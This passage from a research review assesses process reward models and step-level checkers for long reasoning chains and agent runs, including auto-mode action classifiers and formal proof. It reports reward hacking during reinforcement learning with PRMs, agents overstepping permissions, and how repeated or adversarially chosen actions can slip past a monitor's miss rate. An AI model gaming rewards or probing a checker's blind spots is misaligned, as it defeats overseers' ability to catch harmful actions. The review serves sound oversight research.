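Researchers have proposed fixes for most of the failures described so far, but they don't seem to have directly tested how chain length affects any of them. We therefore have to infer how well each fix suits long chains from other tests and from how it works.

### Training on thinking traces

If PRMs misjudge thinking traces because they never trained on any, the obvious remedy is to train on some. Zou and colleagues did this with ReasonFlux-PRM, using about 10,000 thinking traces and their final responses. Reliable labels for the steps of a trace are hard to get, so they built a score for each step from three parts:

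- **Alignment** is the similarity in meaning between the step and the matching step of the final response.
- **Quality** is GPT-4o's judgment of whether the step is logically sound.
- **Coherence** is high if the step is closer in meaning to the step before it than text from unrelated traces is.

A weighted average combines the alignment, quality and coherence scores and gives the highest one the most weight, so wrong steps can score too high. If alignment and coherence are both 0.9 and quality is 0.2, the step scores 0.76. But when a solver drops a dead end and tries something new, its coherence score could fall even though the decision was good.

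The whole trace also gets a score, which is the share of right answers when another model attempts the problem several times using GPT-4o's summary of the trace's strategy. ReasonFlux-PRM learns to predict both step scores and whole-trace scores. A trace's total is the mean step score plus α times the whole-trace score.

In the data-selection test described earlier, the solver answered 540 of 758 questions correctly after fine-tuning on the 1,000 traces that ReasonFlux-PRM-7B rated highest. It answered 496 correctly after fine-tuning on the traces selected by humans, and 481 after fine-tuning on those selected by the 72-billion-parameter Qwen PRM. The 540 seems to combine the best results from two values of α, but using one value for every test would change the mathematics total by at most six answers. Much of the benefit came from the whole-trace score. On the three mathematics tests, the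 solver got 444 of 560 problems right with α at 1 and 416 with α at 0.1, where step scores dominate.

In reinforcement learning, Zou and colleagues mixed the PRM's total with a reward for right answers. These are average accuracies over four benchmarks, in percent:

| Solver | Answer checks only | With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | With ReasonFlux-PRM-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 32.6 | 33.4 | 36.4 |
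| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 56.3 | 58.5 | 61.3 |

The second row matters more here because its solver writes thinking traces. Even the ordinary Qwen PRM helped that solver, whereas Liu and colleagues found that mixing in the same PRM's average score made their solvers worse. The studies used different solvers and training setups, so it's hard to know which result is more typical.

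ReasonFlux-PRM also outperformed the other PRMs and majority voting at best-of-N, with a reported average gain of 6.3%. This gain is probably inflated, because the solver had been fine-tuned on traces that ReasonFlux-PRM selected.

None of these results shows that the model checks steps well. On Hard2Verify, it was worse at finding first errors than the ordinary Qwen PRM of the same size. That makes sense, since two of the three parts of its step score don't measure correctness. In its training setup, the input for scoring each step includes the final response, so the model is better suited to scoring finished solutions than to guiding search.

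### Verifiers that write out their checking

A discriminative PRM does the same amount of computation for easy and hard steps, while a generative verifier can write more when a step takes more work to check.

Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, trained such a verifier, ThinkPRM, using only about 8,000 step labels, or 1% of PRM800K. They had QwQ-32B-Preview write checks of PRM800K solutions and kept 1,000 that agreed with the human label on every judged step and fitted within 4,096 tokens. Fine-tuning a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on these checks took 1.5 hours on one GPU. ThinkPRM writes its check, then answers whether the solution is correct. The solution's score is the probability of "yes", so it does not require multiplying step scores.

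Fine-tuning raised the 14-billion-parameter model's F1 from 72.8 with prompting alone to 87.3 on the OlympiadBench part of ProcessBench, and from 67.8 to 85.7 on Omni-MATH. Random guessing would get 39 and 33, so these scores seem to reflect only the verdict on the whole solution and aren't comparable with F1 scores for first-error detection. A discriminative PRM built from the same model and trained on all 712,000 labels was up to 8 points behind ThinkPRM.

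Part of the gain came from the model giving a usable verdict more often. Before fine-tuning, 13% to 19% of its checks gave no usable verdict, often because it got stuck in a loop or started solving the problem itself. Fine-tuning cut this to about 2%. The larger QwQ model didn't benefit in the same way, and on OlympiadBench its share of unusable checks rose from 8% to 15%.

Longer checks were not necessarily more accurate. With prompting alone, accurate checks were mostly under 3,000 tokens, while many inaccurate ones ran to 7,000 or 8,000. The model was often stuck during those long checks, though harder solutions probably also took longer to check.

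Deliberate rechecking worked better. On 200 Omni-MATH solutions, the researchers added phrases such as "Let's verify again" to keep the verifiers going. ThinkPRM made better use of the extra tokens than the prompted model, which got worse beyond 16,000 tokens. The checks in ThinkPRM's fine-tuning data averaged 1,037 tokens and never exceeded 3,669, so it could write useful checks much longer than those it was trained on. This is modest evidence that its checking generalizes to greater lengths, but it shows little about how well it checks long chains, because the underlying model could already reason at length and the solutions being checked were short. The solutions in the fine-tuning data averaged 9.5 steps, with a maximum of 53.

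The number of tokens needed for checking becomes a problem on long chains. The fine-tuning checks used about 130 tokens per judged step. At that rate, a check would reach the 8,192-token limit that Khalifa and colleagues set for scoring after about 64 steps. Checking a full 1,200-step trace would take more than 150,000 tokens, about 2.5 times the length of a 60,000-token trace.

Khalifa and colleagues also noticed that once ThinkPRM labels a step as incorrect, it becomes more likely to label later steps as incorrect, so one mistake can lead to others in the same check. The prompt for the training checks told QwQ to stop at the first incorrect step, so ThinkPRM had little chance to learn what a good correction looks like. Its bias toward labeling later steps as incorrect could also make it worse at accepting a correction.

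### Adding code

In *GenPRM* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the verifier writes a short Python program for each step as well as an analysis in words. A computer runs the program, and the verifier reads the output before it judges the step. If a step gives 3⁵ as 253, the program prints the correct value, 243.

GenPRM also uses a different rule to label steps based on sampled continuations. It divides the completer's chance of success after a step by its chance before the step, and labels the step correct if the ratio is at least 0.8. If a step lowers the chance from 60% to 6%, the ratio is 0.1 and the step is labeled wrong, even though some continuations still succeed. With this rule, the 7-billion-parameter model scored an F1 of 75.2 on ProcessBench, compared with 73.2 using ordinary hard labels.

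The ratio rule can miss a gradual decline in the chance of success over a long chain. If every step cuts that chance by a tenth, every step has a ratio of 0.9 and gets the label "correct". After 50 such steps, the chance is 0.5% of its starting value.

QwQ-32B wrote the training checks, and Zhao and colleagues discarded about half the solutions because a judging model disagreed with at least one label. That left 23,000 examples. These are F1 scores for first-error detection on ProcessBench:

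| Verifier | F1 |
|---|---|
| 7B, same training data, yes or no without writing | 60.0 |
| GenPRM-7B, one check | 75.2 |
| GenPRM-7B, eight checks averaged | 80.5 |
| GenPRM-7B, eight checks averaged, code switched off | 79.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 |
| GenPRM-32B, eight checks averaged | 82.6 |
| QwQ-32B, prompted to check | 83.7 |

Most of GenPRM's gain came from writing out the reasoning, and running code added only about one point. QwQ-32B, which wrote GenPRM's training data, scored higher than every version of GenPRM, including the 32B version with eight checks. So the main benefit of this training is that a much smaller model gets close to QwQ-32B's accuracy.

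Averaging eight independent checks would cut the sampling noise in Lee and colleagues' theorem to about an eighth, but it would not reduce the mistakes that all eight share. It also takes eight times as much compute as a single check. On problems from the AMC 2023 contest, generating extra solutions and taking a majority vote worked better than GenPRM when the token budget was small, and GenPRM worked better only when the budget was large.

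*GenPRM* doesn't break its results down by chain length, and ProcessBench solutions average only five to nine steps. On a long chain, the verifier's input would grow quickly because it includes all the verifier's earlier analyses and program outputs. The numbered steps in the solutions GenPRM checks might help by making earlier facts easier to find, much as marker tokens did in Kraus and colleagues' experiments.

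### Correcting labels for repaired steps

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* adds a judging model that reads each successful continuation, so that wrong steps aren't labelled "correct" when the completer later fixes them. If a later step explicitly corrects the step under review, the continuation counts as a failure for that step. In the invented trace about multiples of 2 and 3, the wrong total in step 2 would then be labelled "wrong", and the correction in step 4 could still be labelled "correct". A PRM needs labels like these to learn to accept repairs.

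Other wrong labels remain, especially on valid steps that the completer couldn't build on. To reduce these, the researchers train a PRM and use it to rescore its own training data. Where the score differs from the label by more than a set amount, they replace the label with the score, then train again. Average F1 on ProcessBench was 30.4 with the raw labels, 44.3 after the correction for repairs and 57.4 after three rounds of relabelling. The final score is about the same as the 56.5 for Zhang and colleagues' PRM trained on PRM800K's human labels, but well below the 73.5 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B.

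This approach should be most useful for thinking traces, where repairs are common, but the study doesn't test the PRM on them. The training solutions averaged only about eight steps, with a limit of 4,096 tokens.

Relabelling could also make the labels worse there. It assumes that when the PRM and a label strongly disagree, the label is more likely to be wrong. If the PRM scores steps that reconsider earlier work too low, relabelling would replace correct labels with wrong ones.

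### Learning from outcomes with a weakest-link rule

Jia and colleagues use neither step labels nor continuations. Their training pushes the weighted average described earlier toward 1 if the final answer is wrong and toward 0 if it is right. This average gives the most weight to the prefixes most likely to contain an error.

Using only the highest error probability failed in training, although it follows the weakest-link principle more directly. The PRM's error probability stayed low until the last step, then rose sharply. The PRM had in effect become an ORM, because the last prefix contains the whole solution and is enough to predict the outcome. The weighted average prevents this by giving every prefix some influence.

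Jia and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter PRM on the *Math-Shepherd* solutions, labeled only by whether their final answers were right. Its average F1 on ProcessBench was 40.2, compared with 27.8 when trained on the original step labels and 38.1 for the next-best method. On Omni-MATH it scored only 19.9, lower than two of the five other methods.

The method did much better with cleaner labels. In another experiment, a 4-billion-parameter PRM was trained on PRM800K solutions, each with one human-derived label for whether it contained any error. It scored 64.3, almost as high as a PRM trained on labels for every step. In training, labels showing which step is wrong seem to matter less than labels showing whether the reasoning is right, not just the answer.

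The chains in these experiments mostly had fewer than a few dozen steps, and Jia and colleagues say it's uncertain whether the weighting would work with hundreds. The arithmetic suggests that late errors are the main difficulty. An error halfway through makes every later prefix wrong, so half the probabilities should be high whatever the chain's length. If only the last prefix is wrong, the others pull the average down. To keep it at 0.94, the temperature has to fall from 0.2 at 10 steps to about 0.14 at 100 and 0.10 at 1,000. The change is fairly small, but lower temperatures bring the method closer to the version that failed.

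The method also mislabels mistakes that are later repaired, because it treats every prefix of a thinking trace as correct if the trace ends with the right answer. Jia and colleagues tested a similar kind of noise by replacing up to 20% of the correct training chains with flawed ones labelled as correct, and F1 fell only from 64.3 to 62.0. In long thinking traces, though, the share of right answers that follow some mistake could be far above 20%.

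### Training without labels or answers

In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) train a PRM without labels or known answers. They take a general language model and insert a plus sign after each step before a supposed first error, and a minus sign after the error itself. The model's probabilities for those signs measure how plausible that error position is. They place several solutions in one input so that earlier ones serve as examples for later ones, then train a PRM to favour the error positions with the best joint score.

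The unsupervised PRM averaged an F1 of about 48 on ProcessBench, compared with 37 for the same language model judging each solution separately. When used to choose the best of eight solutions, it averaged 60.1%, and the supervised PRMs averaged between 60.0% and 60.8%. These last scores are too close together to be much evidence of the PRMs' quality.

Gadetsky and colleagues used Cheng and colleagues' minimum-based method to train three solvers with reinforcement learning. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the solver, training with a supervised PRM collapsed in fewer than 50 updates. Training with an unsupervised PRM, built from the same model and solutions as the supervised one, lasted the whole run with no sign of reward hacking, as it did with a smaller solver. With the third solver, Qwen2.5-7B, both PRMs eventually led to reward hacking. Gadetsky and colleagues don't yet know why the unsupervised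 PRM was more robust.

Training took 5.5 hours on eight GPUs, compared with 4.25 hours for the supervised PRM. Long chains would take more compute because several solutions have to fit into one input. A 128,000-token window would hold only two traces of 60,000 tokens.

The scoring rule also has a length bias because it adds up log-probabilities over steps. If the language model gives the plus sign a probability of 98% at every step of a flawless chain, then with 194 steps or more, the rule scores an error at the first step as more likely than no error. Gadetsky and colleagues trained on PRM800K's short solutions, where this would rarely matter.

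### Larger sections and looking ahead

A verifier can also score sections of a chain instead of single steps, which gives it fewer verdicts to get wrong. With a 2% false-alarm rate per verdict, it accepts 36% of flawless 1,000-step chains when it scores them in 50 sections, but almost none when it scores every step. This helps only if a section of 20 steps is about as easy to judge as one step. If the verifier flags a section whenever it would have flagged any step inside it, the false-alarm rate per section is 33%, and it accepts no more flawless chains than before.

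Judging whole sections could still help when a mistake is later corrected. Steps 1 to 5 of the invented trace contain a wrong total and its correction, and reach the right answer. A verifier could accept that section for its result without approving every step.

There is little evidence so far that judging whole sections makes PRMs more reliable on long chains. PRMs did poorly on DeltaBench even though they judged whole sections. In Yang and colleagues' test, splitting traces at words that signal reflection improved the Qwen PRM's result by only one problem. Sections also vary in length, so a PRM that overrates long passages might need a correction for length like the one in *CoLD*.

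At each step, the bi-directional method of Chen, He and colleagues estimates both whether the steps so far are correct and how likely the solver is to reach the right answer from there. The second estimate, a forecast, can flag a chain that has no errors but isn't making progress toward the answer, which a check of past steps alone would miss. Combining the two also fits their finding that an ordinary PRM is better at detecting errors early in a chain and a value model is better later on. After the solver corrects a mistake, the forecast can rise even if the score for past steps stays low. But the forecast depends on the solver, so it can become outdated when the solver changes.

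*The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* uses a different form of lookahead, processing the steps in reverse order as well as forward so that later steps can inform the scores of earlier ones. This could help when a late check exposes an early mistake. The later steps must already exist, which limits the method's use in search. Both methods target ordinary mathematics solutions, so their value for thinking traces is still unclear.

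### Giving up step scores

Lee and colleagues recommend a generative ORM for long chains because it judges the whole solution once, so there are no step scores whose errors can accumulate. Their experiments support this recommendation better than their theorem does. The generative ORM was the most accurate of their four verifiers, and it tended to beat majority voting by more in subjects with longer solutions. Its looser filter also kept more long chains in the training data.

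Khalifa and colleagues compared two ways of filtering the checks used to train a verifier. They trained one verifier on 65,000 checks that matched every step label, and another on 128,000 that only had to match the final answer. The first guided search clearly better on 100 MATH problems, despite having about half the data.

Label quality could explain the disagreement. Khalifa and colleagues used human step labels on short solutions, while Lee and colleagues used labels from a language model across 14 subjects. Keeping only the data that matches the step labels may be worth the loss if the labels are good, but such a strict filter discards too much if the labels are noisy or the chains are long.

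A verifier can also combine the two designs. ThinkPRM learns to check every step but gives each solution a single score at the end. This seems sensible for long chains because it avoids multiplying step scores and still trains the verifier to find errors. However, the check itself would still have to be very long.

The case for an ORM is weaker where there is no answer key. A person has to read a new proof or research plan closely to judge whether it is right, and usually knows by then where the first error is. Labeling only the outcome therefore saves little work.

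An ORM trained on problems with known answers can also score solutions to problems without them. But its training labels also reward right answers reached by bad reasoning, which are common on olympiad-level problems. People who can't check an answer themselves most need the reasoning to be sound, and they can't tell from a single verdict where an error might be.

The unsupervised PRM needs no answer key, but it depends on a language model that can already recognise errors. On problems too hard for that model, its judgments may be no more useful than having no labels.

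### The approaches compared

| Approach | Failure it addresses | Evidence on long chains | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on thinking traces (ReasonFlux-PRM) | Unfamiliar style | Moderate for choosing traces and for training solvers, poor for finding errors | GPT-4o judgments and repeated attempts for each training trace |
| Written checks (ThinkPRM) | Shallow checking, few labels | Weak. Longer checks help, but the solutions were short | About 130 tokens per step, often more |
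| Written checks with code (GenPRM) | Calculation errors, noisy labels | None | Written analysis and code for every step, times eight with averaging |
| Correcting labels for repaired steps | Wrong steps labelled "correct" | None. Training solutions averaged eight steps | A judging model and repeated training |
| Weakest-link training | Lack of step labels | None. Late errors may get lost | Low, but needs final answers |
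| Unsupervised PRM | Lack of labels and answers | None. The scoring rule has a length bias | About 30% more training time than a supervised PRM |
| Scoring larger sections | Accumulating false alarms | Weak. PRMs still do poorly on DeltaBench | Less precise location of errors |
| Adding a forecast of success | Correct steps that lead nowhere | None on thinking traces | Retraining as the solver changes |
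| Generative ORM | Accumulating step errors | The best available, though from 14 subjects with mostly short solutions | One written check per solution, final answers for training, no location of errors |

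## Can step-level checking supervise tasks that run to hundreds of steps?

Someone who can't judge a large piece of work as a whole, such as a new research result or a major change to a company's software, might still be able to judge each step. They could also label enough steps to train a process reward model (PRM) to do the judging. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists several PRMs for agents, which are AI systems that act through software, for example by running commands or browsing the web.

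Using step-level checking for oversight depends on three premises:

- A checker can judge a step from the step itself and a limited amount of context.
- The record shows what the system actually did.
- The checker's mistakes are rare and independent enough that they don't add up to an unreliable verdict.

On long chains, the assumptions most likely to fail are that the checker has the context it needs to judge each step and that its mistakes don't accumulate. Judging step 400 may require evidence from step 30, and the checker has hundreds of chances to be wrong.

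A model's written reasoning can mislead a checker at any length. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained a small model on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding only the answer. On 18 of the 40, cutting the model's reasoning short at different points hardly changed its answer, so checking that reasoning would reveal little about how the model reached the answer. Agents are easier to check in this respect because a logged command did run, but outsiders often don't get the log. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, found that only 38% of 24 automated research systems had released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

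### When a step is an action

An agent's step might be a command, a file edit or a click on a web page. The labels "correct" and "wrong" fit such steps less well than they fit steps in algebra. *AgentPRM* (2025) gives the example of an agent that clicks the wrong button and immediately goes back, which does no lasting harm. It therefore scores steps on promise and progress. *AgentProcessBench* adds a neutral label for steps such as trying a valid web address that returns an error. Neutral steps were the hardest for the tested models to judge, and the models tended to label them "correct".

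Training labels are also harder to get. Labelling one 500-step run by sampling eight continuations from each step to the end of the task would take about a million further actions. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) calls this kind of labelling infeasible for complex, long tasks. *SWE-TRACE* (2026), which covers software agents with runs of up to hundreds of steps, uses a PRM that scores steps against a written rubric.

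*A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that many web actions depend on what the agent typed or opened earlier, so a checker often needs more context than the current page. For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), Qi, Yin and colleagues had annotators mark the mistake responsible for each of 486 failures and record what it contradicted. In software runs averaging 120 steps, 73% of these mistakes contradicted the task instructions and 24% contradicted something earlier in the run. In runs averaging 29 steps, where agents used tools and talked to users, the figures were 52% and 46%.

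So a checker that sees only the current step and the instructions could in principle catch most of the decisive mistakes in the software runs. To catch the rest, it would also need to see the earlier steps. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a travel-planning run in which an agent recorded nightly hotel prices as the price for two nights. Later checks corrected the budget for food and activities but kept the wrong hotel total. A checker that compared those later steps with the recorded price would have found nothing wrong.

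### Finding the decisive mistake in a long log

To test step-level checking on long tasks, researchers have given models the log of a failed run and asked where it went wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) calls a mistake decisive if correcting it, and letting the later steps adjust, would have turned the failure into a success. The goal is to find the earliest decisive mistake. Three experts spent 84 hours annotating 184 logs, or about 27 minutes per log.

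The best of three methods, mostly using GPT-4o, named the exact step in 14.2% of cases. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, all three methods scored close to 0%. That group probably contains only about a dozen logs, since the researchers divided 58 logs into five groups. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) found no clear effect of length among the dataset's shorter logs, which have at most ten steps.

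*LongRCA Bench* is much larger, with 1,140 failed runs averaging 156 steps. This is how often three methods, all using the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, named the exact step:

| Steps in the log | Whole log in one prompt | ECHO | RCTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–63 | 21.4% | 27.9% | 34.8% |
| 64–129 | 6.2% | 11.4% | 18.5% |
| 130–172 | 2.8% | 7.1% | 21.2% |
| 173–220 | 0.9% | 7.9% | 18.6% |
| 221–728 | 1.9% | 6.1% | 23.6% |

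ECHO examines the log at several levels of detail and uses a vote. RCTA, which Zhang, Feng and colleagues developed, summarises segments of the log and retrieves the original text of suspicious steps. It then checks whether an agent introduced the error or received it in another agent's instructions.

Reading the whole log at once almost stops working beyond 130 steps. RCTA loses nearly half its accuracy after the shortest group of logs but doesn't keep falling. A random guess on a 150-step log would be right 0.7% of the time, so 20% accuracy is still far better than chance. The effect of length is hard to isolate because the groups also contain different tasks. RCTA was 38.3% accurate on software repairs, which average 287 steps, but 25.0% accurate on service tasks, which average 55.

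Stronger models improved RCTA's accuracy only a little. On a fixed subset of 200 logs, it identified the right step in 27.0% of logs with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 30.0% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 31.5% with Kimi K3. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a different method that reached 36.2%, but still advises developers to keep humans involved in diagnosing failures.

Human annotators also disagree about which step caused a failure. When two LongRCA annotators labelled the same log independently, they chose the same step only 40.3% of the time, and their choices were more than 20 steps apart in 38.1% of cases. A long run with several mistakes may have no single obvious cause. Experts later resolved the disagreements, but a method that matches the final labels 24% of the time may be closer to human performance than it looks.

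In 50 failed runs examined by Qi and colleagues, annotators found an average of 7.6 mistakes per run, only one of them decisive. The agent later repaired 62% of the others, while 31% persisted to the end and 7% remained but had no effect. Even a perfect step checker would therefore flag seven or eight mistakes in a typical failed run, most of which the agent later fixed.

TrajDebug tries to separate these cases. It has to quote both the wrong statement and the text it contradicts, then look for later evidence that the agent fixed the mistake. On the 120-step software logs, it identified the right step in 24.4% of logs, against 17.4% for the best models with a simple prompt, a difference of six logs out of 86.

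Every log in these tests comes from a failed run, so the methods only have to find what went wrong. A supervisor usually has to work out which runs failed as well, so false alarms on successful runs also matter, and these tests don't measure them.

### A 500-step software task

The false-alarm rate determines whether a person can keep up. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier checks each action and blocks dangerous ones. According to gu-log (2026), Anthropic measured a false-alarm rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real actions. The classifier also missed nine of the 52 real cases (17%) in which the agent had overstepped. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

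Suppose a company runs 100 software tasks of 500 steps each, and ten of the runs contain one harmful step. The checker misses 17% of harmful steps, and a reviewer spends five minutes on each alarm. If errors are independent, the workload depends on the false-alarm rate like this:

| False-alarm rate | False alarms per run | Harmless runs with no alarm | Alarms that are real | Review time for all 100 runs |
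|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04% | 0.2 | 82% | 29% | 2.4 hours |
| 0.4% | 2 | 13% | 4% | 17 hours |
| 2% | 10 | 0.004% | 0.8% | 84 hours |
| 10% | 50 | practically none | 0.2% | 417 hours |

At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, the reviewer examines about 208 steps instead of 50,000, and the checker catches about eight of the ten harmful steps. Even then, 24 out of 25 alarms are false. At 10%, roughly the rate at which the best PRM on Hard2Verify flagged correct proof steps, the reviewer would need more than ten full working weeks to check the flagged steps.

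Human reviewers can also make mistakes. In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks and approved or rejected the agent's actions. Partway through, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers rejected it, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

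A reviewer as inattentive as these testers would stop only about one of the ten harmful steps in the example. That is probably too pessimistic, since someone whose job is to investigate alarms should be more careful than a programmer trying to finish a task. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic was testing its own product.

Still, the flat rate is the best evidence here that a step checker can remain reliable over a long session. It concerns danger, though, which a checker can often detect from a single command, while judging whether an edit is the right way to fix a bug usually takes more context. Even danger can depend on context, because uploading code to a private repository is routine but uploading it to a public one can be a leak. Anthropic improved the classifier mainly by giving it more of this context.

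An earlier version of auto mode did much worse in an outside test by researchers from HKUST and ETH Zurich. The test's 128 scenarios varied in how precisely the user had specified the task and how much damage a mistake could do. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that the classifier missed 81.0% of the actions it should have blocked and raised false alarms on 19.8% of the others. At those rates, the reviewer in the example would get about 100 false alarms per run, and the checker would miss eight of the ten harmful steps. A checker's error rates on ordinary work may therefore be a poor guide to its error rates on unclear cases.

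Independence also matters for misses. If one misunderstanding leads to three harmful steps and the checker has an independent 17% chance of missing each, it misses all three only 0.5% of the time. But a checker with the same misunderstanding may miss all of them. Repeated attempts raise the chance that a harmful action gets through. If an agent tries three different versions of the action, at the same independent miss rate, at least one gets through 43% of the time. Claude Code limits this by returning to manual approval after three blocks in a row.

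The average miss rate would be almost meaningless for a system that deliberately looked for what the checker misses. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested something similar by inserting synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. But the attacks came from testers, not from an agent that had learned what the classifier overlooks.

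### What the alternatives need

Other kinds of checking avoid some of these problems, but each has its own requirements:

| Approach | What it needs | Effect of a longer task |
|---|---|---|
| Testing the outcome | A test that captures what people want | Little effect on the verdict, but failures are harder to trace |
| Claims a program can check | A fixed format and a trusted way to check each claim | More claims to check, usually at little cost |
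| Summaries checked level by level | Summaries that keep the details that matter | More levels, each of which can lose a detail |
| Formal proof | A precise formal statement of the goal | More computing time, but no accumulation of errors |

Outcome tests are the simplest option when they exist. If a program passes a good set of tests, it hardly matters whether the agent took 50 steps or 500. But a final test comes too late if the agent has already deleted important files, and it won't detect damage outside the program being tested. *SWE-TRACE* notes that a final test also often doesn't show which decisions mattered.

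Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, had a model write its reasoning about chess moves in a form that a program can check. The model first learned from 10,000 examples to list candidate moves in a fixed format and state what each one captures, how play might continue and how likely it is to win. A program extracted these claims and checked them against the rules and the chess engine Stockfish. During reinforcement learning, the model earned rewards for accurate claims as well as for the best move, with more weight on the kinds of claim it still got wrong.

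With Qwen3-8B, this method found the best move 53.6% of the time, about the same as the 53.4% from rewarding the move alone, but the reasoning was much better. The average error in the stated chances of winning was 22 percentage points instead of 45, and the model chose the move it had rated highest 98% of the time instead of 72%. The same pattern appeared on grade-school mathematics.

The model has no learned PRM to exploit, and a program can check the thousandth claim as reliably as the first. But Stockfish plays far better than the model, so this is not a case of a weaker supervisor checking a stronger system. Most research plans and business decisions have no equivalent of Stockfish. The program also can't detect important considerations that the format can't express.

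Summaries require less structure. An agent could summarise every ten steps, then every ten summaries, and so on. A 500-step run would have 50 summaries at the first level, five at the second and one at the top. A reviewer could start at the top and follow anything suspicious down to the original steps. A run ten times as long would need only one more level.

Summarizing is difficult because the writer has to know which details will matter. In the travel example, the summary "Found a hotel within budget" would hide the confusion over nightly prices. If each level of summary keeps the crucial detail 95% of the time, the detail survives three levels 86% of the time. RCTA uses summaries to choose which original steps to read. Replacing its summaries and retrieved steps with evenly spaced excerpts lowered exact accuracy from 28.0% to 22.0% on 200 logs, though the difference could be due to chance.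 The model also often had the decisive step in its input and still chose another.

### Why formal proofs can be long

Formal proof is the only form of step-level checking that clearly works on very long chains of steps. People or AI systems write definitions, theorems and proofs in Lean, a precise language, and a small program called the kernel checks that every inference follows from the rules. de Moura (2026), the language's chief architect, adds in *Lean* that users can export proofs and check them with independent programs.

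A PRM estimates whether each step is right, so every step brings a new chance of error. A proof assistant's kernel applies the same fixed rules to every step. If those rules are sound and correctly implemented, the kernel never accepts an invalid step, and an accepted proof with a million steps is as trustworthy as one with ten. A bug in the kernel could still let a false proof through, but people have to trust only one small program rather than a separate judgment at each step. If the kernel rejects a proof of a true statement because something is missing, filling the gap takes the author time but doesn't make the final result less reliable.

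All three premises hold here. Each step lists the facts it uses, so the kernel doesn't have to infer which earlier passages are relevant. The kernel checks the proof itself, so how the author actually thought of it doesn't matter. For large projects, mathematicians also map all the formal statements and how they depend on one another. *From Trust to Verification* (Simons Foundation, 2026) calls this map a "blueprint". It lets people work on one part without understanding the whole.

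AI has made such proofs much easier to produce. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes a system that has worked on open problems for roughly 24 hours and produced complete, machine-checked proofs. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that after OpenAI's AI-generated work resolved the Navier-Stokes problem about the motion of fluids, GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean and check it. Even in mathematics, the method isn't universal, because many proofs still exist only in ordinary prose.

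Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what people intended. Someone could prove that every even prime greater than 2 is a perfect square, which is true only because there are no such primes. A more realistic mistake might be a condition that accidentally excludes every interesting case. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) notes that, for OpenAI's results from August, a person still has to read the formal statement and decide whether it is the right question. The reader also needs to check the definitions it uses, but this is usually far less work than checking the proof.

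The same problem arises with software. De Moura reports that a general-purpose AI converted a widely used compression library to Lean and proved the code correct for every possible input. The meaning of that proof depends on how "correct" is defined. If the definition required only that decompressing a compressed file returns the original, a program that copied files without shrinking them would pass. For a task like planning a good holiday, nobody knows how to write a complete formal definition of success.

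### Is step-level checking worth the investment?

The case for step-level checking is strongest where mistakes are irreversible. An outcome test can't undo a leak, so a checker has to examine the action before it happens. Anthropic's testers did this poorly. Even at 4% precision, a checker can reduce 50,000 steps to a few hundred that a person might be able to review.

Judging steps as well as outcomes can also help select better attempts. In *AgentProcessBench*, a model chose among eight attempts at each research question. With DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking as the judge, accuracy was 56.6% when attempts were selected by predicted success alone and 64.2% when step verdicts were also used. These percentages are consistent with a test of 53 questions, so the gain would be only four questions. An imprecise diagnosis can still help an agent improve. When Qi and colleagues turned TrajDebug's diagnoses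 into advice and had agents repeat the same tasks, success rose by 10.8% on average.

Step judging may also be fairly easy to improve. Reinforcement learning on 800 labelled runs raised a model's accuracy on 200 other runs from 55.3% to 74.6%. But the benchmark has five runs of every task, so some of the gain could come from the model having seen the same tasks in training.

The case against relying on step-level checking is that a learned checker only gives a model's opinion, which Ding and colleagues rank in the lowest group of evidence, far below formal proof and executable tests. More labels won't fully solve the problem if human experts disagree about where a run went wrong. A checker that approves 500 steps may also convince people that the whole task succeeded, although every step can look reasonable while the agent pursues the wrong goal. Spending on better tests, clearer specifications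 and tools for formal proof would produce checks that don't weaken in this way.

Whether step-level checking is worth funding depends largely on what the checker has to decide. It seems worthwhile for questions that can be answered from a single action and some known context, such as whether a command deletes data or exceeds the user's permission. For judging whether a 500-step task achieved its purpose, the evidence favours funding outcome tests and formal specifications first, and using step checkers to help people find the cause when a test fails.
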